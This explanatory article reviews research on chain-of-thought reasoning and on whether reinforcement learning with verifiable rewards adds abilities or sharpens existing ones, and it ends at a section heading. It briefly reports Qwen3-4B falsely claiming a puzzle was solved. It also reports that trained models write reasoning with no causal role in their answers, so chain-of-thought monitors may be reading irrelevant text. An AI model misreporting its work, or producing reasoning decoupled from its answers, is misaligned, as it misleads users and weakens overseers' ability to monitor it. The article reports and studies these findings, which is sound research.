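Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups in a row, and someone makes six swaps: 2 with 5, 1 with 3, 5 with 4, 4 with 1, 3 with 2, and 1 with 3. A model that notes the ball's position after each swap writes 5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 3. For each number, it needs only the previous number and the next swap, so each step takes the same small amount of work whether there are six swaps or 6,000.

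A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this inside its layers. It can save rounds by working out the joint effect of each pair of consecutive swaps at the same time, then combining the results in the same way. Six swaps take three rounds this way, and 1,000 take ten. But the number of rounds keeps growing with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a harder version of this game, where each move can rearrange all five items. Models learned to solve the task if they wrote down the arrangement after each move, but those that had to answer directly mostly got about 20% right, no better than picking one of five numbers at random.

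Li and colleagues tested whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from. They trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. Those models did not solve the task well, so the benefit came from reading the results back. The same models did much better at adding up a list of numbers and finding the remainder after dividing by seven, which a network can do largely in parallel.

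The steps also have to contain something useful. When Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, they also had a model write a row of dots as long as the calculation would have been. It did no better than when answering directly. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this, since a dot passes no intermediate result back to the bottom layer.

### How many steps a problem needs

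Theorists have worked out which problems become solvable as a model writes more steps. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve one kind of modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gave a more general answer, which depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

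| Written steps | Steps for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n | 10 | Little more, with no known problem where the steps help |
| About n | 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cup game |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
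| Any fixed power of n | – | Solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for Boolean circuits, which compute an answer by combining true and false values through simple gates. A transformer that writes T steps can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing one gate's output at each step. To compute "B and not A", for example, it writes the value of "not A", then looks up that value and combines it with B.

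These results weaken one argument against scaling. Some critics cite proofs that a transformer can't do certain simple kinds of sequential reasoning, whatever its weights. But those proofs apply only to a transformer that answers immediately, not to one that can first write as many steps as it needs.

The theory is less informative about what a real model will do. It rests on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and it concerns inputs that can be arbitrarily long. Combining swaps in pairs takes only 20 rounds for a million swaps, so a model with 100 layers has enough layers in principle, but Li and colleagues' small models did not learn such a shortcut. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them. In Li and colleagues' version, the weights can differ for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the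 largest numbers of steps would probably take too much compute to run on a big model.

### An ability already in the weights

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few problems with worked solutions in the prompt before the real question. The model then wrote its own solution in the same style. This helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent steps that did not make sense. Chain-of-thought reasoning therefore looked like a clear case of an emergent ability, and Wei and another group included it in a list of such abilities they published the same year.

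But the threshold applied to models that nobody had trained to reason in steps. LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out their sums benefited at a tiny fraction of that size. Developers later trained many small models on examples of written reasoning, and these could use a chain of thought with a few billion parameters or fewer. The right training examples could therefore give a model the ability with much less compute than scaling it up.

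Other experiments suggested that the prompt worked mainly by getting large models to start writing steps, not by teaching them how to reason. According to Li and colleagues, later researchers found that the instruction "let's think step by step" could replace the worked examples, and that examples containing mistakes also helped.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou removed even that instruction. A model normally continues with its most probable token at each position. When a base model is given an arithmetic question, that first token might be a number, which commits it to an answer before it has calculated anything. Wang and Zhou had the model start from each of several of the most probable first tokens and continue as usual. Some of these continuations worked through the problem step by step. The model also tended to be more confident of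 its final answer in those cases, so the researchers could use its confidence to pick out the better continuations.

The ability to reason in steps can be latent in the weights and still be new to the system. Wang and Zhou drew it out by choosing a different first token, without changing the base model. Yet if a problem needs more sequential work than the layers allow, the system can solve it by writing out intermediate steps but not otherwise. Even if later training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes step-by-step answers common, users still get a system that can carry out much longer calculations.

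### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In principle, a model that can write enough steps should be able to follow a simple procedure for as long as necessary. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four kinds of puzzle and made the puzzles gradually larger. They chose puzzles over mathematics tests because models may have seen the answers to published tests in training, and because a program can check every move in a puzzle.

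The best-known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed almost completely on harder ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they were usually well below their output limits. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Including the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may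 be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the design of the tests was to blame. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a solution with 12 or 13 disks, so a model could not have listed the moves for larger puzzles. Someone who repeated the experiment had also seen a model write that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. Lawsen credits the reply largely to the AI model Claude Opus.

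The reply's strongest point was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple tests included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Those versions have no solution, so the models that failed them could not have succeeded.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of this and, in a revised version, dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But most of the failures remained. Models had mostly collapsed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. With eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 of 255, long before any length limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the token limits and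 suggests that models misjudge how much room they have, which could explain why a model stops early but not why it makes an illegal move.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the attempts succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens each, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Listing the moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. The program is a standard exercise that models have probably seen many times, so writing it doesn't show that they could have worked out the method themselves. But the result fits Apple's finding that giving models the method made no difference. The models already had the method but had difficulty carrying it out move by move without a mistake.

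A low, steady rate of mistakes would be enough to produce something like a collapse. If a model gets each move right with the same probability and never corrects itself, its chance of a perfect solution falls as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
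| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This effect can make a steady error rate look like a sudden loss of ability, just as it can make a smooth improvement look like a sudden new one. A model that gets 99% of moves right would fail at around eight disks without having reached any barrier, and a small gain in accuracy would let it solve much larger puzzles. When Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most probable token, it still collapsed at eight disks. That rules out random choice of tokens as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

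A constant error rate can't explain, however, why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model's training data contained few examples. If so, its performance depended more on its training data than on the length of the task.

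Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they gave the model the current position each time and asked for only a few moves. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They mostly followed the rules but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

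The River Crossing results were very different when the test used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves but repeats a simple pattern. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is short but takes careful search because very few sequences of moves work.

The models in these tests are now more than a year old. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, has done far better on related puzzles, the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Its scores rose with thinking time and preserved reasoning, as one would expect if written steps help a model solve problems. But a player sees the result of every move in these games and can recover from a mistake, whereas one illegal move invalidates a list of 1,023 moves. Astra's results are evidence against a general barrier to planning, but they don't show whether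 it could write out a very long solution by hand without an error.

Small models that answer without a reasoning phase still make the old mistakes. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and then an illegal one. Its answer continued to 63 moves and ended with a claim that the puzzle was solved, although solving it takes at least 127.

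### Problems unlike the training examples

No one outside the companies that build the big models knows exactly what those models saw in training, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from the recall of similar solutions. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on an artificial task. The models applied two kinds of operation to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models wrote out the resulting string after each one.

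The models got 100% right on the combinations of operations they had trained on. When models trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, accuracy fell to 0.01%. Accuracy fell to zero when the test included an operation the models had never seen. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

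Some models had never had to move the first letter to the end twice, which turns LAMP into AMPL and then MPLA. They always got the first step right and almost always got the second one wrong. In other cases, models wrote the wrong steps but got the right answer. Moving a letter and replacing the letters give the same result in either order, so a model that had learned only one order used it for both.

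Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the model's training data. They found much the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 14 billion. If that holds generally, making a model larger won't fix the problem.

The training examples may account for part of the failure. In the three combinations that these models saw, whenever the first instruction was a move, the second was a letter replacement. A model could therefore ignore the second instruction in those problems and still do perfectly in training. A model also picked up new combinations quickly once they made up about 0.015% of the examples. A sceptic would say this shows that developers have to patch every gap with more data. It could equally mean that the models had learned nearly everything they needed,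 and that more varied training would have closed the gap in advance. A language model trained on much of the web has seen far more than three combinations of anything common.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter puzzles leave out much of the complexity of natural language. They also can't measure how far a real question is from a commercial model's training data.

In other experiments, written steps helped models with unfamiliar problems. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared transformers trained to write steps with others trained to answer directly. On several tasks, the models that wrote steps did well on problems outside their training distribution, while the others failed. On one task, both kinds failed on such problems, whatever format the steps took.

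A possible explanation is that a long problem can be new even if every step in it is familiar. Someone who can add single digits and carry can add numbers longer than any they have seen before. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that learns only single steps and applies them repeatedly. With T steps and n training examples of each kind of step, one part of the bound on the model's error is proportional to √(T/n). Making the problem four times longer therefore doubles that part, and using four times as many examples returns it to its original size. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise considers cases where the test problems don't overlap with the training problems.

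This analysis assumes that the model uses the same rule at every step. Zhao and colleagues' models apparently did not, because what they did at the second step depended on what they had done at the first. Whether a chain of thought works on a new problem may therefore depend mostly on whether training has taught the model steps it can reuse in any order. Developers can influence this, and it probably varies a great deal between subjects.

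### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model can also write reasoning that it doesn't use. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models by RLVR on 40 kinds of problem, including geometry, logic puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. They cut each model's reasoning short at different points and made it answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer even when cut off at the start, the reasoning had not affected the answer. They also removed any statement of the answer from the reasoning and gave it to another model without the question, to see whether the reasoning alone pointed to one answer.

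In the main experiment, on a model with 3 billion parameters, training improved accuracy but reduced the reasoning's influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks. By the end, that influence was close to zero in 18 tasks. The reasoning also became less useful to the other model in 17 tasks. In some cases, it had become a vague plan with no calculation.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer the same problems without reasoning. This worked about as well as training with reasoning on tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both measures, but accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower on tasks where the reasoning had scored high on at least one.

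The results fit the theory of written steps well. If a network can learn to do a task within its layers, rewarding correct answers doesn't push it to rely on what it writes. The steps should matter when the task needs more sequential work than the layers can do. The study shows that a gain in accuracy after training a model to reason may have nothing to do with the reasoning, though it doesn't show that chains of thought are useless. Someone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought could therefore be reading text that played no part in the answer.

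Yu and colleagues found that examples could largely correct this. They chose eight tasks on which the model's reasoning had almost no effect, and first trained it on up to 512 explanations written by o3-mini, without the final answers. After RLVR, its answers depended much more on its reasoning. Accuracy, which had levelled off at about 30% without the examples, rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. The model could evidently learn more from step-by-step reasoning than it had discovered through its own attempts. All the models in the study had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might have found useful steps without the examples.

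## Evidence that reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model can already do

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns only from its own answers. This is the main reason to suspect that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable instead of adding new ones.

### One step of training

Many published studies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek also used for its reasoning model R1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes a group of solutions, say eight. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward, r, with those of the whole group:

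A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token of the right solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to A. Then it moves on to other problems.

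If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce at least one right solution in about a third of such groups. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than one group in 100 will contain one.

### The best that training could do

Some developers add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes solution y, and q(y) the probability that the trained model does. Training then tries to maximise

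average reward − β × average of ln(q(y)/p(y))

where both averages are over the trained model's solutions and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)) has to be the same for every solution, because otherwise moving a little probability to the solutions with higher values would improve the total. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

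The best possible training therefore reweights the base model's own solutions. With β = 0.2, it multiplies the probability of each right solution by 148 relative to the wrong ones. A base model that was right 5% of the time would be right 89% of the time after training. If one right solution was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. A solution with a base probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

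But no solution starts with a probability of exactly zero, so the limit in practice is the number of solutions that training can sample. If the model would solve a problem once in a million attempts and training makes 800 attempts, the chance of even one success is about 0.08%. Practice on easier problems might raise those odds first, as Patel's Believer argued.

The formula also shows that ideal reweighting makes a model succeed more often on every problem the base model can sometimes solve. If a real model can no longer solve some problems after training, the cause must be how it was trained in practice. For example, the training may have sampled too few solutions, or taught the model habits on one problem that hurt it on another.

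### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers test whether training has added abilities by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing what they can solve. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at large k measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve at all.

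Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test at each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is 1 − 0.95^128, or 99.9%. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both measures. The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts.

Researchers usually make more attempts than k to reduce the effect of luck. If a model solves a problem in c of n attempts, the estimate is

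pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Three successes in 256 attempts give a pass@16 of about 18%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for several families of models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with copies that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six mathematics tests ranged from school word problems to AIME, a difficult American competition. They also tested models on programming and on geometry problems with pictures. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

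The trained models did better in one or a few attempts, but the base models gained more from extra attempts and eventually overtook them. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Two models that other groups had trained specifically to do well on AIME started almost 30 percentage points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them. Results in programming and geometry were similar.

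Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and saved copies during training. This table shows its results on the training problems and on 821 similar problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
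| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by about 3 points and coverage fell by more than 4. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and three produced models whose pass@256 on the new problems equaled or slightly exceeded the base model's. The evidence that RLVR fails to widen coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that RLVR narrows coverage.

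Results on individual problems fit the view that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of them.

Yue and colleagues then checked whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on those solutions was as low as on its own more typical solutions. This is weak evidence, both because the sample is small and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution, so a few improbable but decisive tokens barely affect it. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering the probability of ten tokens from 50% to 1% raises the perplexity by only 4% but makes the whole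 solution about 10^17 times less likely.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, on reasoning written by the stronger model R1, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This makes the main result more convincing, because it shows that the test can detect wider coverage when training provides it. It doesn't show how R1 came to reason that way, since R1 is a much larger model and had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

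Most of the models in the study were small compared with the big companies' models. In a later talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same outcome in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a stronger model from the French company Mistral. They explained the result by contrasting language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which found moves that no human expert expected. A long text can take roughly 10^10,000 forms, compared with their figure of 10^768 for Go. They argued that a model needs pretraining to guide it to right answers in such a large space, but that this guidance also keeps it close to what the base model would have written. They suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or interaction with tools might overcome the limit.

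### Lucky guesses

A model that makes many attempts at a problem may get the right answer by accident. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that reasons badly in many different ways could therefore appear to have wide coverage.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model might reach correct answers by guessing. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all of its tests. For mathematics, they read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one to five of six, and the trained model to four of six. But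 these checks cover few problems, and whether a solution is sound can be a matter of opinion. One AIME solution printed as an example of the base model's correct reasoning contains two addition errors, with 1924 in place of 2024 and 805 in place of 905. The errors cancel out and the method is right, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter version of pass@k that counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read, so they used a small reasoning model as the judge and checked some of its decisions by hand. A base model with 32 billion parameters caught up with its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary pass@k, but on the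 stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that 10% of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.27, and the GRPO formula gives sound chains an average A of about +1.42 and flawed ones about −0.16. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. If sound and flawed chains lead to the right answer equally often, both averages are zero and training no longer favours sound reasoning. This may have happened on the tasks where Yu and colleagues found that training raised accuracy but the written reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

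The objection weakens the claim that base models have wider coverage, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't refute sharpening. By Wen and colleagues' own account, training makes sound chains of thought more common when the model already writes some, which is reweighting. The judge was itself a reasoning model, so it could also have been biased toward solutions in a familiar style.

### Agents that use tools

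The web contains a lot of mathematics and programming, so a base model might well contain the right solutions already. Tasks that take many rounds of interaction with software are much rarer in ordinary text. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used such tasks for a harder test of the sharpening view. In WebShop, one of their three benchmarks, a model searches a simulated online shop and must buy a product that meets a set of requirements. The other two test whether a model can call software tools correctly. Success in all three depends on what the model does in the simulated environment, so a model can't succeed just by guessing a final answer.

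The researchers compared 14 base models with the post-trained versions their developers had released. The models came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families and had 3 to 35 billion parameters. Base models don't come with a format for calling tools, so the researchers gave them a simple harness that described the tools and converted the models' text into commands. The harness didn't include any examples of solved tasks.

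The base models were much less accurate when given one attempt, but in most settings they overtook the post-trained models when given enough attempts. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 solved over 85% of the tasks within 128 attempts as a base model and 56% after post-training. Post-training raised the share of tasks that it solved on every attempt from zero to 26%, but also raised the share that it never solved from 12% to 44%. Larger base models caught up with their post-trained versions in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the largest Gemma base model needed about three, while the smallest had still not caught up after 128.

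To compare all 14 pairs, Oh and colleagues calculated how much a model gains from extra attempts:

S(K) = average of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), for k from 1 to K − 1

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a positive tax can mean either lost coverage or faster success, so the base model didn't necessarily solve more tasks in all 36. In the earlier example, the base model that solves every problem 5% of the time has an S(128) of about 0.16. The trained model that solves 60% of the problems every time and the rest never has an S(128) of zero, which makes the tax 0.16. But a trained model that solved every problem half the time would lose no coverage and still have a tax of about 0.14, because it would rarely need many attempts. The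 crossing curves are therefore better evidence of lost coverage than the count of 36.

The main tests also turned off the post-trained models' thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it acts. This was partly because some of the models have no such mode, and partly because the researchers counted attempts rather than tokens, so long reasoning would have given those models extra compute. The main comparison therefore leaves out much of what reasoning training is for. When the researchers turned thinking on for two large models on one benchmark, accuracy and coverage both improved, but the base models still caught up.

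Developers rarely publish how they post-train their models, but these had probably been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which caused the loss. In a smaller experiment in the same study, Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by using it to train an already post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With a standard algorithm, accuracy rose from 21% to 47%, but pass@128 fell from 77% to 55%. When they made the model's attempts more varied on problems it kept failing and less varied on those it had mastered, accuracy rose to 61% and pass@128 fell only to 70%. Much of the lost coverage was therefore avoidable, as the formula for ideal training would suggest, although even this method left pass@128 below where it started.

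### Getting the gain without training

If RLVR only sharpens a base model, researchers should be able to get a similar improvement without changing the model's weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this with power sampling, which picks solutions in proportion to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability of generating solution y and α is greater than 1. This makes probable solutions more common and improbable ones rarer.

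Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions, whereas the common practice is to sharpen each token's probabilities separately. Suppose that a solution can begin with step A or step B. Step A leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and step B leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. If α is 4, sharpening the first step separately gives B an 84% chance, because B's total probability is 0.6 and A's is 0.4. Power sampling gives A a 61% chance, because the solution that begins with A is the most probable complete solution. Power sampling can therefore favour a less probable step that leads to a more probable solution.

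Nobody can list every possible solution, so the algorithm repeatedly revises a draft. It picks a random position in the draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the new version is more probable than the old one, the algorithm keeps it. If the new version is half as probable and α is 4, the algorithm keeps it one time in eight. After many rounds, the distribution of drafts is close to the intended one.

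Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beat it on a test of short programs. Power sampling needed no training or checker, and its answers stayed varied over many attempts. The GRPO model had been trained on mathematics, so the programming result doesn't show that power sampling would beat reinforcement learning on programs. Power sampling is also slow, but a later version in *Power-SMC* (2026) ran 7 to 40 times faster, with results at least as good in 13 of 16 comparisons.

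*Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from something the model already had.

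Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Even random rewards could therefore strengthen the patterns a model already uses most, in this case reasoning that resembles computer code.

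A second explanation is that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the model's developers acknowledge possible contamination in its technical report. Other researchers reject the clipping explanation because they find the bias too small, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family.

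The instructions also seem to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of real problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Apparently, a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that even random updates then reinforce.

The results with random rewards show that some of the gains credited to RLVR came without the model learning new mathematics. They don't show this for RLVR in general, since correct rewards still did better and random ones worked best on one model family and an old test. They also cast some doubt on the coverage results, because Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5, and a base model that has memorised part of a test will appear to have wider coverage than it has.

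In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used recurring patterns in models' internal activity to identify kinds of reasoning step. They then had a base model write the solution while they steered it towards the kind of step a reasoning model would take. This recovered much of the reasoning model's advantage, which suggests that such models mainly learn when to use skills the base model already has. But the results were very different for models trained by reinforcement learning and for distilled ones, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that the two methods have different effects.

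### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several of these explanations on the same models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RLVR, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to get the same improvement from the base model in other ways.

Power sampling did not consistently improve AIME scores over taking the most probable token each time. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the improvement from RLVR in three pairs of models. Some of the failure on AIME may have come from the sampler and the 8,192-token limit. Power sampling increased the share of responses that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%, and the share with no final answer from 12% to 22%.

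Using tokens from the trained model worked much better. At each position, the researchers compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If the tokens matched, the base model generated the next token as usual, and if they differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. They made this substitution at about 4% of positions, yet it raised accuracy to 18.4%, a gain equal to 90.5% of the improvement from training.

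The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement. The later choices contributed more, and simple rules could not replace them. For example, the trained model used "Wait" almost six times per response, often before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell from reading them which ones mattered.

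This result supports the sharpening view because the base model wrote 96% of the text. It could carry out the algebra and follow a promising approach once it had started on one, and the experiment didn't require it to learn a new kind of step.

But the result counts against pure sharpening, the idea that RLVR only strengthens what the base model already prefers. If that were true, power sampling should have recovered most of the gain, and so should using the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed. After the same opening word, the second method gave an accuracy of 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's tokens. The trained model had evidently learned which token to choose where the base model's preferences were unreliable.

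Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that power sampling also departs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points. Zhang and colleagues report that the base model's confidence helps predict where training changes its choices most. The base model's probabilities therefore contain much information about where the difficult choices are, but less about how to make them. Rewards from a checker can supply information about how to make those choices, even if the model itself produced every rewarded solution.

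The coverage test also gave a mixed result. In 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training had not widened coverage. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that RLVR creates solutions the base model could never write.

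The combined responses also averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to about 250 borrowed tokens per response. Most of these probably made no difference, but gains at the choices that decide the outcome multiply. If solving a problem requires getting 20 choices right, raising the success rate on each from 50% to 95% would raise the chance of solving it from about one in a million to more than one in three.

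## Evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities, and under what conditions

Reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, because only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems that would widen a model's coverage are therefore the ones that provide the least signal.

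Larger groups, meaning more attempts per problem, take more compute and don't always help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that they did not change a small model's final performance. Most studies that report new abilities therefore first raise the model's chance of success, by having it practise easier tasks or by giving it outside help.

### Longer training and longer answers

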